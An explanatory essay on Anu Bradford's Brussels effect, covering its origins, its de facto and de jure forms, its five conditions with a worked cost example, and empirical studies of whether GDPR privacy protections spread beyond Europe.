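# Anu Bradford's Brussels effect: its origins, its de facto and de jure forms, and the GDPR evidence

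## Where the idea came from and its two forms

In December 2006 the European Union adopted REACH, a regulation on the registration, evaluation and restriction of chemicals. It covers about 30,000 substances and applies to every company that wants to sell in the EU, wherever it is based. American chemical producers opposed it, and the US government tried for a long time to block it. Once REACH was law, Dow Chemical announced that all of its production would comply, although it could have limited the changes to products for European customers. Revlon and L'Oréal likewise reformulated their whole ranges. According to the legal scholar Anu Bradford (2014), in *Exporting Standards*, the companies did this because making separate products for separate markets would have cost more than making a single product to the strictest rule.

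Bradford, who teaches at Columbia Law School, named this pattern the Brussels effect, after the city that houses the main EU institutions. The term means the spread of EU rules beyond the EU through market forces, without treaty or coercion. She introduced it in *The Brussels Effect* (Bradford, 2012), an article in the *Northwestern University Law Review*. A shorter version, *Exporting Standards*, appeared in a law and economics journal in 2015. Her book, also called *The Brussels Effect* (Bradford, 2020), expanded the argument with case studies of competition law, the digital economy, consumer safety and the environment. Maria Patrin (2021), reviewing the book in *Anu Bradford, The Brussels Effect*, found the core theory already well developed in 2012 and saw the new evidence as the main addition. However, Bradford's account of how EU rules become part of other countries' laws did change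 between the article and the book.

### From the race to the bottom to the California effect

Critics of globalisation had long warned of a "race to the bottom". They argued that when one government relaxes its environmental rules, production there becomes cheaper, firms move there or threaten to, and other governments relax their own rules to keep them. By the time Bradford wrote, much of the evidence contradicted this prediction. Firms had not relocated to pollution havens in large numbers, and capital had not fled higher corporate taxes on the scale critics expected, although there were still some examples of the race.

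David Vogel, a scholar of business regulation at the University of California, Berkeley, described movement in the opposite direction in *Trading Up* (1995). In his "California effect," stricter rules spread from a large, strict market to other jurisdictions. The usual example is car emissions, on which California has often set tighter limits than the federal government or other states. In a 2006 account by the law professors Jack Goldsmith and Tim Wu, General Motors responds by building all its American cars to California's standard, because one design costs less than two.

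Vogel's 1995 book, however, describes companies that, once they faced strict standards in one place, had reason to lobby for similar standards elsewhere. Jens Frankenreiter points out in *Cost-Based California Effects* (2022) that the book does not suggest carmakers redesigned the cars they sold in states without such standards. The two mechanisms are easy to confuse because cleaner cars reach the rest of the country either way, but only lobbying depends on the other states' legislators to act. Bradford uses both explanations. *Exporting Standards* introduces the California effect as a result of economies of scale in production, yet cites Vogel's book for the step in which exporters lobby their home governments.

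### What Bradford added

Before 2012, scholars knew the California effect mostly through anecdotes and single cases. Bradford set out to specify the conditions under which it should occur: a large market, the capacity to regulate it, the political will to do so strictly, regulatory targets that cannot move away, and operations that firms cannot profitably split between markets. Earlier writers had confined the effect to a small group of environmental laws and had largely ruled it out for consumer protection and for rules on how goods are made. Bradford also found it in food safety, chemicals, privacy and competition law.

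Bradford's most distinctive claim is that convergence doesn't require governments to adopt the same rules. Most of the literature looked for a lax government formally adopting a stricter one's rule. Bradford argued that this often doesn't happen, but that global business may still follow EU rules. Her examples are American competition, privacy and food safety law, which stayed the same while companies adjusted to EU rules. If she is right, researchers who only compare statutes will miss much of the EU's influence. Bradford also disagrees with the political scientist Daniel Drezner, who held that disagreement between great powers produces rival standards. She argued that, where the conditions hold, the stricter regulator prevails even if the other power never gives way.

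The EU is also freer to regulate than California because no higher government can pre-empt its rules. California cannot set rules that conflict with federal law unless the federal government grants it a waiver. The World Trade Organization can authorise sanctions against discriminatory or unjustified trade barriers, but it cannot force a member to repeal them, and fields such as privacy and competition lie largely outside its rules.

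Other scholars had already studied how the EU exports its law, but Patrin notes that most concentrated on what the EU actively does, through trade agreements, partnerships with neighbouring countries or the promotion of universal principles. Bradford focuses on companies. When rules spread by treaty, states must negotiate, ratify and enforce it, and any of those steps can fail. Coercion requires a threat or a sanction. Governments may also willingly adopt strict rules to attract foreign investors, as some did with American accounting and bank-capital standards. In the Brussels effect, companies follow the EU's rules without any bargain or threat between governments. They would usually prefer different rules, but giving up European customers would cost them more than complying. Bradford's term for this is "involuntary incentives".

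Such incentives are closer to coercion than the definition implies. The EU shuts non-compliant goods out of its market and fines offenders, and *Exporting Standards* uses the term "soft coercion" in its closing pages. Still, in a case like Dow's, the EU compels compliance only for sales in Europe. Dow's decision about its other customers was commercial, and that is the decision the theory has to explain.

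### The de facto and de jure forms

The de facto Brussels effect occurs when firms that must follow an EU rule in Europe choose to follow it in other markets too. The de jure Brussels effect occurs when legislators outside the EU adopt EU-style rules as their own law.

In Bradford's original account, the de facto form comes first and produces the de jure form. Suppose two American manufacturers compete at home, but only one exports to Europe. The exporter adapts its whole production to the EU standard and bears the cost, while its rival keeps the cheaper process and can undercut it. The exporter now gains if the American government imposes the EU standard on all manufacturers, since it has already paid for compliance and its rival has not. The rival will oppose such a law because it would have to comply too. Whether the de jure form follows therefore depends on which firm has more political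 influence. A 2020 review from the Cato Institute, a free-market think tank in Washington, describes this sequence in the case of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law. American technology firms first worried about its costs, then lobbied Congress to use it as a template so that competitors without European business would face the same costs.

Bradford adds that this order solves the problem of implementation, because companies have changed their practices before the law passes. That is true of exporters, but purely domestic firms, whose costs the lobbying is meant to raise, still have to make all of those changes.

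The de jure form has since become broader. In *Exporting Standards*, its definition includes a market cause, in which exporters adjust to EU rules and lobby legislators, who respond. The article recognises that EU rules also spread through "voluntary legislative borrowing", agreements with candidate and partner countries, and sanctions, but it treats these as separate from the Brussels effect. The 2020 book ties the de jure form less closely to exporters. In Patrin's summary, foreign governments adopt EU-like rules "often" under pressure from multinationals, which allows for other causes. Frankenreiter cites the book's pages on privacy for one such cause, the adequacy decision. This is a finding by the European Commission that a country protects personal data well enough for data to flow there freely. A government that wants this finding has a reason to legislate even if no exporter asks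 it to.

In an interview the following year, *The European Union in a globalised world*, Bradford (2021) treated lobbying by companies as one mechanism within "a broader set". Foreign governments also use EU law as a template, which is made more attractive by the EU's political influence, bargaining power, expertise and offers of technical assistance. Detailed rules in many languages are also easier to copy for countries whose agencies and courts have less experience. The concept had broadened since *Exporting Standards*, where Bradford wrote that the Brussels effect lets poorer countries outsource regulation to a more resourceful agency, meaning that they benefit when the EU makes products safer or stops a harmful merger worldwide. In the interview, Bradford used almost the same sentence to refer to countries that copy EU statutes.

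The theory's boldest claim, made in the abstract of *Exporting Standards*, is that market forces alone are sufficient to turn EU standards into global ones. The publisher's description of Bradford's 2020 book says they are "often sufficient". In the interview, Bradford repeats the unqualified claim but applies it to the de facto form, where the conduct of firms can confirm or refute it. The claim cannot extend to the wider de jure form, which includes bargaining and technical assistance by EU officials. That form also includes statutes that legislatures copy because they admire the drafting, although the original definition ruled out willing adoption. Similarly, Frankenreiter separates the copying of laws from the cost-driven effect because legislators who copy can still choose something that suits their country better. On the wide definition, any foreign law modelled on an EU law counts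 as a de jure Brussels effect, so a resemblance between the two texts does not establish that the market was the cause.

### Legal reach and the GDPR

Some foreign firms follow EU rules simply because EU law applies to them. This compliance is not a Brussels effect, because it falls within the law's legal reach, meaning the cases the law covers by its own terms. The GDPR, the most discussed test of the theory, shows where that reach ends.

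The EU adopted the GDPR in 2016, and it has applied since 25 May 2018. It binds firms directly, unlike the 1995 directive it replaced, which each member state had to turn into national law. A firm needs a legal ground to handle personal data, such as consent or the firm's own "legitimate interests", whose limits regulators and courts decide. To obtain consent, a firm must clearly describe each intended use, and people may withdraw their consent at any time. A firm generally may not make its service conditional on consent to uses of data that the service does not need. People can also demand to see their data, correct errors, have data deleted when the firm no longer needs it, and take a copy to a competitor. Fines can reach 4% of a company's worldwide annual turnover. American law, by contrast, generally lets a business collect and share what it learns about its customers as long as it describes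 its practices honestly. The exceptions are certain sectors, such as credit reporting, and states with their own privacy statutes.

Under Article 3, the GDPR covers firms that handle data in the context of the activities of an establishment in the EU, even if the servers are elsewhere. It also covers firms without one when they offer goods or services to people in the EU or monitor their behaviour there. It generally does not cover dealings in which neither the business nor the customer is in the EU.

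A hypothetical American website, run entirely from the United States, sells subscriptions at home and in France. If a subscriber in Lyon asks it to delete her data, the GDPR applies under Article 3, and the site is obeying the law when it complies. A subscriber in an American state with no privacy statute has no such right under the GDPR. If the site deletes his data anyway because it has extended its European procedure to everyone, that is the de facto Brussels effect. The de jure effect occurs when another subscriber's state passes a law modelled on the GDPR. The site must then delete her data under American law, and so must a local competitor that has never had a European customer. The site does the same thing in all three cases, so an observer who sees it delete everyone's data learns little without knowing which law applied to each subscriber.

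A firm with a European subsidiary is harder to classify. In *Google v CNIL* (2019), the EU's Court of Justice held that the commercial and advertising work of Google's French subsidiary was enough to bring the company's data handling within Article 3. A broad reading of that judgment could extend the GDPR to some users outside Europe. Frankenreiter thinks the court is unlikely to go that far if the customer, the headquarters and the business units involved are all outside the EU. Before the GDPR took effect, Facebook moved its users in Africa, Asia, Australia and the Middle East from its European subsidiary to an American company, and some commentators thought it did so mainly to escape European enforcement.

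Thibault Schrepel (2026), in *Where EU digital law stops*, examined the scope provisions of 34 EU digital acts in August 2026 and counted 20 that reach firms with no establishment in the Union. None of the five acts from 2000 to 2015 did so. The GDPR introduced the modern clause that requires such firms to keep a representative in the EU, and 12 of the 34 acts now contain one. The EU's AI Act reaches furthest, since it can apply wherever someone uses a system's output in the Union. In Schrepel's example, a Californian company sells résumé-screening software to a Texan employer, who uses the scores to fill a post in Paris. Such clauses increase the number of foreign firms that must meet EU rules for part of their business, and the de facto effect can only start with such firms. The clauses also bring under EU law some conduct that would otherwise look like a response to market forces. If the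 Californian company adapts its software for the Texan employer, it is complying with a statute that already applies to it.

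## The theory: five conditions for a rule to spread

A firm subject to an EU law must first decide whether to comply or give up its European customers. If it complies, it must then decide whether to adopt the compliant products or practices only in Europe or everywhere. Of Bradford's five conditions, market size, regulatory capacity, stringency and inelastic targets affect the first decision, while non-divisibility affects the second. Bradford considers all five to be necessary, so a rule should fail to spread if any of them is missing.

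### Conditions for compliance in Europe

Market size matters because a firm that refuses to comply loses its European sales. Firms weigh those sales against the cost of adjusting, which includes the initial redesign and recurring expenses such as licences and approvals. The sales are worth most to firms that could not easily find other buyers at home or in third countries, so the EU's market power varies by industry. Bradford's example is the End-of-Life Vehicles Directive, which regulates recyclable parts and toxic heavy metals in cars. Japanese and Korean carmakers, which had a strong presence in Europe, adapted to it, while American manufacturers, which exported almost no cars to the EU, hardly changed. But General Motors and Ford had plenty of European customers at the time and served them from factories in Europe, so their American cars may have stayed the same because production was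 already divided.

Regulatory capacity means the expertise, institutions and sanctions needed to make and enforce rules. The European Commission, the EU's executive, proposes legislation and can take member states to court if they fail to implement it. It has imposed record fines on Microsoft and Intel and ordered them to change their conduct. Capacity is strongest in fields close to the single market, such as competition and trade. Member states have kept most of their powers over energy policy and corporate taxation, so the EU has few rules to export in those fields. Bradford also argues that fast-growing Asian economies had not become sources of global rules because their markets had grown faster than their regulatory agencies.

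The third condition, stringency, is the political will to adopt rules stricter than those of other jurisdictions. A product must meet the strictest jurisdiction's rule to be sold there, and it will then usually meet the laxer rules elsewhere too. A government that dislikes an EU rule could displace it only by adopting a stricter one, which it would presumably dislike more. Bradford traces the EU's strictness partly to the precautionary principle, which lets regulators act on reasonable grounds for concern before anyone has quantified a risk. American agencies generally have to quantify the risk first and show that a rule's benefits outweigh its costs.

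Until the 1980s the United States had stricter consumer and environmental protection than the EU, and European firms adjusted to American rules. After the accounting scandal at the energy company Enron, Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which many regarded as the world's strictest standard of corporate governance, so the EU could not set the global rule in that field.

The word "strictest" also implies that rules can be ranked on a single scale. Bradford recognises that one jurisdiction may be stricter on one point and a second on another. A firm that cannot separate its markets then ends up following a combination stricter than either law. If the two laws contradict each other, no single version of a product or policy can comply with both. China's rules on online speech are a different problem for the theory, because they are stricter than Europe's but technology companies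 do not adopt them worldwide. In her 2021 interview, Bradford explained that these companies would rather be associated with European values. That is plausible, but it relies on the regulator's legitimacy, which is not one of the five conditions.

A regulatory target is inelastic if it cannot move elsewhere to escape the rule. European consumers stay in Europe, so a company must either meet the EU's safety rules or give up selling to them. Capital is more mobile. If the EU imposed a very high corporate tax, some companies would incorporate elsewhere, and a tax on financial transactions could send trading to other financial centres. Scholars disagree about whether Sarbanes-Oxley raised standards abroad or drove foreign companies off American stock exchanges. Facebook's transfer of non-European users to its American company is an intermediate case, because the users stayed where they were but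 the company could move its legal relationship with them.

### Non-divisibility

When these four conditions hold, a foreign firm has good reason to comply in Europe, but it may still sell a cheaper, non-compliant version everywhere else. An EU rule becomes global only if keeping different standards in different markets is impossible or too costly for the firm. Bradford says this fifth condition, non-divisibility, "does the most analytical work in the theory". She distinguishes legal, technical and economic non-divisibility.

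The legal kind is easiest to see in mergers. In 2001 the Commission prohibited General Electric's $42 billion acquisition of Honeywell. Both companies were American, and the American authorities had already cleared the deal. But the companies could not merge in the United States and stay separate in Europe, so the most restrictive authority's decision determined the outcome worldwide.

Bradford's main example of the technical kind is data handling. In *Exporting Standards* she wrote that Google struggled to isolate its European data collection and so had to adjust its operations globally. She later added the GDPR's principle of "privacy by design", which pushes firms to build data protection into a product from the start and so favours a single design.

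Her other technical example is weaker. Under the EU's emissions trading scheme, airlines had to buy permits for the whole of any flight that took off from or landed at a European airport. On a flight from San Francisco to London, only 9% of the emissions occurred in EU airspace, against 29% over the United States, 37% over Canada and 25% over the high seas. The airline paid for the emissions outside EU airspace because the directive legally covered them. A Brussels effect would require the airline to apply the European rule to a flight the directive didn't cover, such as one from San Francisco to Tokyo.

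Economic non-divisibility arises when separate production is possible but too expensive. The chemicals regulation REACH is the standard case. Dow and Revlon applied it to their whole production, and Estée Lauder uses a single safety standard for 95% of its output. Genetically modified crops are a less obvious case. An American farmer could in principle grow one variety for Europe and another for the domestic market, but would have to keep pollen from drifting between fields, and everyone along the supply chain would need separate equipment, storage and shipping containers. Some farmers have chosen to grow only crops that the EU has approved, wherever they sell them.

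Bradford also says that a single standard helps a firm preserve a uniform global brand, a reason that does not depend on any difficulty in production. *Exporting Standards* mentions this in passing. By 2021 she had given it more emphasis, arguing that some firms could easily treat their markets differently but do not want customers elsewhere to feel that the company cares less about them than about Europeans.

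Where companies can cheaply treat the EU separately from other markets, the effect stops at the EU's border. A company that pays a European minimum wage to its workers in Europe gains almost nothing by paying it in other countries, and it can vary working hours, holidays and pensions just as easily. Film distributors used region codes on DVDs to set different release dates, content and prices in different regions. Bradford also includes car emissions, because manufacturers use different technologies to meet different national limits. This is more surprising, since car emissions are the textbook case of the California effect. Whether a product is divisible evidently depends on the period and the manufacturer as well as on the kind of product.

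### A worked example

An example with invented figures separates the two decisions. A foreign firm earns a profit of 300 in the EU before a new rule arrives. Complying there costs 50. Extending the rule to its other markets would reduce its profit in those markets by 80. Keeping two versions instead would cost either 20 or 120. The table shows the firm's gain compared with leaving the EU and carrying on as before elsewhere.

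| Choice | Two versions cost 20 | Two versions cost 120 |
|---|---|---|
| Leave the EU | 0 | 0 |
| Comply in the EU only | 300 − 50 − 20 = **230** | 300 − 50 − 120 = 130 |
| Apply the rule everywhere | 300 − 50 − 80 = 170 | 300 − 50 − 80 = **170** |

The firm stays in the EU in both cases. It applies the rule worldwide only in the second, where keeping two versions would cost more than the profit lost by extending the rule.

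Let *P* be the firm's European profit before compliance costs, *C* the cost of complying in Europe, *L* the profit lost by extending the rule worldwide, and *D* the cost of running two versions. The firm stays in the EU if *P* − *C* exceeds the smaller of *L* and *D*. If it stays, it extends the rule when *L* is less than *D*. Because *P* affects only the first decision, a larger European market makes the firm more likely to comply but does not by itself make it more likely to extend the rule. Sales outside Europe matter more to the second decision, since *L* tends to grow with them while much of *D* may be a fixed cost. A company with a small European business and a large one at home has the most to lose by extending the rule.

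Non-divisibility can also work against the EU. If the European profit were 120 instead of 300, the firm would still gain 50 by staying if separation were cheap. If separation were expensive, even its best way of staying would leave it 10 worse off than leaving, so it would withdraw from the European market and the rule would not spread.

### Is non-divisibility known in advance?

The example gives both costs, but outside observers seldom have such figures. They see a company using one standard and infer that two would have cost too much. If that inference is the only evidence, the explanation is circular, because it uses non-divisibility to explain why firms extend EU rules and then treats the extension as proof of non-divisibility.

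Bradford's wording leaves her open to this objection. In *Exporting Standards*, the condition holds when the benefits of a single global standard exceed the benefits of using laxer rules elsewhere, which comes close to saying that firms choose uniformity when they prefer it. The article also lists corporations' business practices among the things that determine divisibility, although the theory should predict those practices. The brand argument adds to the problem because a company that extends a rule can be said to be protecting its brand, while one that doesn't can always be said to have had no brand at stake.

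The objection is weak against legal non-divisibility. Anyone could have known in 2001, before the Commission decided, that General Electric and Honeywell could not merge in only one country. Economic non-divisibility is harder to establish, but an engineer can estimate the cost of a second production line before a rule takes effect. The facts about pollen and storage were also available before any farmer chose, even if Bradford's explanation came afterwards.

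Technical non-divisibility is the most vulnerable kind because it can disappear. Years before the GDPR applied, Bradford remarked that new technology might let companies separate internet searches that they could not separate at the time. She added that non-divisibility gives companies an incentive to develop products that are easier to divide. Companies could therefore follow an EU rule worldwide at first and later only in Europe, without any change in the law.

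A fair test has to establish the cost of separation independently before looking at what firms do. The theory predicts that as separation becomes cheaper, more firms should apply EU rules only in Europe. The GDPR is a good test case because a website can usually infer a visitor's country from their IP address and show different pages to different visitors. If most sites still applied EU rules to everyone, cost alone could not explain it.

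### The conditions in 2026

Bradford put the EU economy at about $17 trillion, ahead of the United States at just over $15 trillion, and counted 500 million consumers. Since then the United Kingdom has left the EU and the American economy has grown well beyond the EU's. The EU market is still large enough to meet the condition for most global companies, because few could abandon some 450 million mostly affluent customers. Britain's departure also removed an obstacle to EU financial regulation, since Bradford had described British opposition to it as almost guaranteed.

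Stringency is more in doubt. In November 2025 the Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a set of amendments to simplify the EU's digital laws. The part on artificial intelligence has become law, but the part on the GDPR has not. Lexie White, in *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance*, reported in October 2026 that the Council, which represents the member states, had agreed its position, but that negotiations could not begin until the European Parliament had one too. Negotiations may be delayed, since the Swedish business federation Svenskt Näringsliv reported in *Digital Omnibus* on 7 December that a split within the Parliament's largest group, the European People's Party, had led the Parliament to pause its own talks. So when Stan (2026), in *Europe's red-tape bonfire has pleased almost no one*, described the EU as weakening the GDPR, she was referring to a proposal.

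The Commission's most far-reaching proposal was to change the definition of personal data so that data would not necessarily count as personal even if someone could use it to identify an individual. Wojciech Wiewiórowski, the European Data Protection Supervisor, warned that this would narrow the concept considerably, and the member states rejected the change. The Council accepts smaller relaxations. According to The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns* (2026), websites would no longer need consent for cookies that measure audiences, and organisations would find it easier to deal with "unfounded or excessive" requests. The Council would also allow some use of sensitive data in developing AI systems, subject to safeguards.

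Such changes would not necessarily end the Brussels effect, because the EU's rule only has to remain stricter than the others. A milder rule may even spread more easily. In the example above, the firm could run two versions for 20. If a milder rule cut the profit lost by applying it everywhere from 80 to 15, the firm would now do so, unless the milder rule also made running two versions cheaper. But the rule would give people outside Europe less protection. The EU would lose its position only where another jurisdiction became stricter on the same point.

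Bradford had long predicted that the greatest check on the EU's regulatory power would come from inside the EU. She expected the growth of that power and resentment over the euro crisis to provoke a backlash that might return some powers to the member states. The check has come from inside, but the roles are almost the reverse of what she expected. The Commission proposed to loosen the GDPR in the name of competitiveness, and the member states defended its central definition. The closest thing to a return of powers is minor, with the Council wanting companies to report cyber incidents through national portals instead of a single European one. Bradford and two co-authors had warned against a European retreat from regulation in an April 2025 *Foreign Affairs* essay, "Europe Could Lose What Makes It Great".

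Bradford argued that foreign governments could do little to counter EU rules. The EU's aviation emissions scheme fits that view poorly. After the United States, China and India objected, the EU suspended the scheme in 2013 for flights to and from other continents. The United States has since put similar pressure on the EU over its digital rules. In February 2025 President Donald Trump signed a memorandum threatening tariffs on countries whose digital taxes, fines or regulations burden American companies. In a joint statement that August, the EU and the United States committed to addressing "unjustified digital trade barriers", although the Commission maintained that its digital laws were not negotiable.

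It is hard to tell how much this pressure contributed to the Digital Omnibus, since European industry was also asking for relief and, according to Stan, still finds the pace too slow. But tariffs expose a gap in the theory, because the five conditions concern the costs of the firm that has to comply. A tariff on European cars or wine raises costs for exporters who may have nothing to do with the disputed rule, which gives them a reason to lobby Brussels against that rule. The EU can then become less willing to regulate strictly even though its market is as attractive as before.

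The EU's AI Act, which regulates AI systems according to the risks they pose, will be a new test of the conditions. Charlotte Siegmann and Markus Anderljung applied them to the Commission's draft in *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence* (2022). They forecast that parts of the law would spread in both forms, and thought the de facto form particularly likely among large American technology companies with systems that the draft classed as high-risk. In June 2026, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2026), members approved a law postponing the high-risk rules. The rules will now apply from December 2027, or from August 2028 for AI built into regulated products, according to the October 2026 update of European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025). One reason for the delay was a lack of regulatory capacity. The European standards bodies had twice missed their deadlines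 for the technical standards that companies would use to show compliance, and had published only one by October 2026. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, considers the changes "more cosmetic than real" and thinks the EU has mainly bought itself time. If so, the strict requirements will take effect largely unchanged, and companies will have until the end of 2027 to work out whether they can comply with them only in Europe.

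## Evidence from firms: did the GDPR change practice outside Europe?

The best-known evidence that companies extended GDPR changes beyond Europe comes from their own announcements. On 17 April 2018, five weeks before the law applied, Facebook announced new privacy protections for all its users worldwide. Google announced changes on 11 May. Both companies already used essentially the same privacy policy for Americans and Europeans, and both rewrote it for everyone. In her 2020 book, Bradford presents such cases as evidence of non-divisibility.

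In the same week, Facebook's transfer of non-European users to its American company became public. The GDPR would otherwise have protected almost 1.9 billion Facebook users, according to Reuters' *Facebook to put 1.5 billion users out of reach of new EU privacy law* (2018), and the transfer covered 1.5 billion of them. In *Facebook user terms limit EU privacy law* (2018), SBS News quoted the company's reply, "We apply the same privacy protections everywhere." Earlier that month, its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, had said that Facebook would apply the law globally "in spirit", but he had not committed to it as a worldwide standard. The transfer is compatible with the announcement because Facebook could offer users in India and Germany the same settings and still ensure that only the German users could turn to a European regulator.

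Some settings also differed between the EU and the United States. Facebook had said it would use face recognition only if people turned it on. Users in the EU had to opt in, but Frankenreiter notes that the feature was on automatically for many Americans. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the American agency that polices deceptive business practices, made this one of the allegations behind its $5 billion settlement with Facebook in 2019. The GDPR gave these Americans no remedy, but the FTC could act because Facebook had, in the agency's view, broken its promise.

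Other companies separated their markets openly. Until May 2018, Amazon's American, British and German sites carried privacy policies with essentially the same content. On 22 May, Amazon rewrote the European ones and left the American one unchanged. The new European text suggests that Amazon had stopped tracking emails in Europe. Facebook took a uniform approach with another of its services but separated markets for WhatsApp. In late April, WhatsApp posted a German policy that described users' GDPR rights at length, but it kept its American policy unchanged from August 2016 to January 2020.

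### Promises in privacy policies

To find out which response was typical, Frankenreiter collected the privacy policies of 693 websites every week from late November 2017 to October 2019. Of these, 357 were among the most visited sites in the United States and had operators outside the EU. The other 336 were popular sites in Germany and the United Kingdom, included for comparison. For the American sites, he collected the version shown to American visitors, because the GDPR generally did not cover those visitors.

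The American policies changed more around 25 May 2018 than at any other time in those two years. Between April and July, 178 sites added at least 10% new text, compared with 20 between the previous November and February. However, 133 sites added nothing, and only 66 rewrote their policies as thoroughly as Google and Facebook did. For the 67 services where Frankenreiter had both an American and a European policy, the European one gained more new text, by an average of 13.7 percentage points.

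A revised privacy policy does not always give all users new rights. Pinterest revised its policy for all users but gave only those in the European Economic Area the rights to see, correct and delete their data. Frankenreiter therefore had 246 of the sites coded by hand, using their policies from 2 April and 1 October 2018. The coders looked for nine items that the GDPR requires, seven of them rights for users and two concerning the legal basis for collecting data. They also recorded whether a site offered each item to everyone or only to Europeans. The table gives the results for October.

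| Sites and users | Average score out of 9 | Sites meeting more than half of the items |
|---|---|---|
| European sites, European users | 6.13 | 73 of 96 (76%) |
| American sites, European users | 2.98 | 52 of 150 (34.7%) |
| American sites, American users | 1.23 | 10 of 150 (6.7%) |

The last figure understates how common the de facto Brussels effect was, because most of the 150 sites did not meet the GDPR's main requirements even for Europeans, and the theory applies only to firms that comply in Europe. The 52 sites that met those requirements for Europeans are a better base. They include all 10 sites that gave Americans most of the protections, because a protection offered to everyone counts for both groups. About one in five of the complying sites therefore extended most of the protections to Americans. Even that share may be too high, because the 52 leave out companies like Amazon that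 put their European terms in a separate policy.

A finding by Marotta-Wurgler and Davis (2024), in *Filling the Void*, seems to contradict this. The two New York University law professors compared the policies that 177 firms showed to American and European users, before and after the GDPR took effect, and found that 75% of the firms used the same policy for both groups.

Much of the conflict disappears once we separate whether a site has the same policy for everyone from how much protection that policy gives. A shared policy may reserve rights for Europeans, as Pinterest's did, or it may give nobody very much. Of the 150 American sites in Frankenreiter's sample, 92 gave Americans and Europeans equal terms, but at least 82 of those met no more than half of the nine items for either group. A high share of sites can therefore have uniform policies even if few extend the GDPR's protections outside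 Europe.

Marotta-Wurgler and Davis also found clear evidence that American policies had moved towards the GDPR. Frankenreiter found some movement too, with 44 of his 150 American sites improving their terms for Americans and 10 making them worse. In NYU Law's interview *Catching Spills* (2024), Davis said that many American policies still fell short of the GDPR and that compliance was imperfect in Europe as well. Both studies found that some American policies moved towards the GDPR and that many stopped well short of it, but they differ more in how they explain this.

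Both rely on what companies promise. Frankenreiter defends this by arguing that a company that breaks its own policy risks FTC action. The privacy professionals he interviewed also dismissed the idea that companies reserving rights for Europeans quietly granted them to others. But a policy may not mention changes in how a website is built, including which outside companies receive data about its visitors.

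### Connections and banners on websites

When someone opens a web page, the browser usually also contacts other companies' servers to load advertisements, videos or tools that count visitors. Each contact can reveal the visitor's internet address, and the outside server may also place a cookie, a small file that lets it recognise the device later. Researchers can count these contacts without relying on companies' descriptions of their own conduct.

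Peukert, Bechtold and colleagues (2022), in *Regulatory Spillovers and Data Governance*, measured the contacts 110,706 websites made with outside companies, roughly every two weeks from May 2017 to November 2018. They placed both the owner and the audience of 68,567 sites (62%) outside the EU, so the GDPR did not legally apply to those sites. Even in this group, contacts fell just after 25 May 2018. The number of contacts had been rising for years and soon returned to its earlier path, faster for sites outside the EU than for those inside it. Across the whole sample, the reduction in contacts that placed cookies lasted until the end of the study. Less popular sites made larger cuts.

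The raw averages changed only modestly outside the law's reach. The 68,567 sites in this group contacted an average of 15.3 outside domains before the GDPR and 15.7 after it. This rise is compatible with the brief fall because Peukert and colleagues measured the fall against an upward trend. The number of domains that placed cookies declined by about 2% in this group, compared with about 6% among European sites with European audiences.

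Even this decline is hard to attribute to the GDPR, because the law could have influenced websites anywhere, leaving no clearly unaffected group for comparison. Peukert and colleagues considered other causes, such as privacy scandals and new tracker-blocking technology, but concluded that nothing else coincided closely enough with the law's introduction to matter much. Their argument is persuasive for the sudden drop in May but less so for the following months.

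Some owners may also have believed that the law applied to them. Its territorial scope was unclear in 2018, and the researchers had to infer a site's audience from its domain name, its language and incomplete traffic rankings, so some sites in the non-European group may well have had European visitors. An owner who removed trackers for fear of a European fine was reacting to the law's legal reach, or to a mistaken idea of it, rather than to the cost of running two versions.

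Frankenreiter nevertheless considers this perhaps the strongest evidence for a cost-driven effect. A company can limit the right to deletion to Europeans by adding a sentence to its policy, but building a site that works with different outside companies for different visitors may be harder. If so, rules that affect a website's structure should spread further than rules that give users rights. He also cites a 2019 study by Adrian Dabrowski and colleagues, which found that many sites already used cookies differently for European visitors.

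Such differences were large by January 2025. Yu, Yin and Zimmeck (2026), in *Global Web, Local Privacy*, had an automated browser visit 525 globally popular sites from servers in ten countries. Each visit lasted 60 seconds, and the browser did not click on anything. Their comparisons use the 420 sites that loaded in every country. Sites connected to an average of 4.8 trackers when visited from Germany and Spain, 50.5% fewer than the average of 9.7 from the eight countries outside the EU. The average was highest in the United States, at 11.7.

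Yu and colleagues also recorded in which countries each site displayed a cookie banner, a notice that informs visitors about data collection or asks for their consent. Of the 420 sites, 119 (28%) showed one in all ten countries, and 97 showed none in any of them. Another 72 showed a banner in exactly two countries, and 68 of those did so in Germany and Spain.

Yu and colleagues use these results to distinguish a Brussels effect from a "Brussels shield", in which sites apply EU rules to visitors in the EU but not to those elsewhere. They see a moderate Brussels effect in the banners that appear everywhere, but conclude that EU law acts mainly as a shield. The lower tracking of visitors in Germany and Spain is evidence only that sites comply where the GDPR legally applies. A complete Brussels effect would have removed the gap between those visitors and everyone else.

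The global sites probably carried their banners over from Europe rather than adding them mainly to satisfy national laws. Privacy laws in all ten countries generally require some kind of notice, but if those laws were the main cause, local sites should show banners too, and in several countries they rarely do. In Canada, Singapore, Australia, India and South Korea, an average of 39.7% of the global sites had banners, compared with 14.2% of popular local sites. In South Korea, whose law requires consent much as the GDPR does, only 1.8% of local sites had one.

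However, American visitors often saw a European-looking notice while much of the tracking continued. The researchers counted any visible notice about data collection as a banner, whether or not it offered a choice. For 36 sites, they also compared accepting the banner with ignoring it. Ignoring it reduced tracker connections by 48.5% in Germany but by only 21.1% in the United States.

The study covers a single point in time, and Yu and colleagues acknowledge that it shows correlation, not causation. It cannot isolate the GDPR's effect, because an older EU law, the ePrivacy Directive, requires consent for cookies that a site does not strictly need. It also cannot show how much tracking there would have been outside Europe without EU law. Peukert and colleagues observed change over time, while Yu and colleagues compared visitors in different places, so a small worldwide reduction in 2018 is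 compatible with a large gap between European and other visitors in 2025.

### The cost of separation or a company's choice

Frankenreiter thinks Bradford and others too often conflate two reasons a company might extend a European rule outside Europe. In a cost-based effect, non-divisibility leads the company to extend a rule it would rather avoid. In voluntary compliance, the company could separate its markets at an acceptable cost but expects to gain from offering the stricter standard, perhaps because customers value it. Both count as a de facto Brussels effect, but only the cost-based kind supports Bradford's argument from non-divisibility.

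Frankenreiter offers several explanations for why a company might need a European law before doing something profitable. The law may make customers elsewhere more aware of privacy, or help them recognise a trustworthy service. Compliance costs may also be largely fixed. A company that has already built a deletion tool for Europeans can offer it to Americans at little extra cost, even if American demand alone would not have justified building it.

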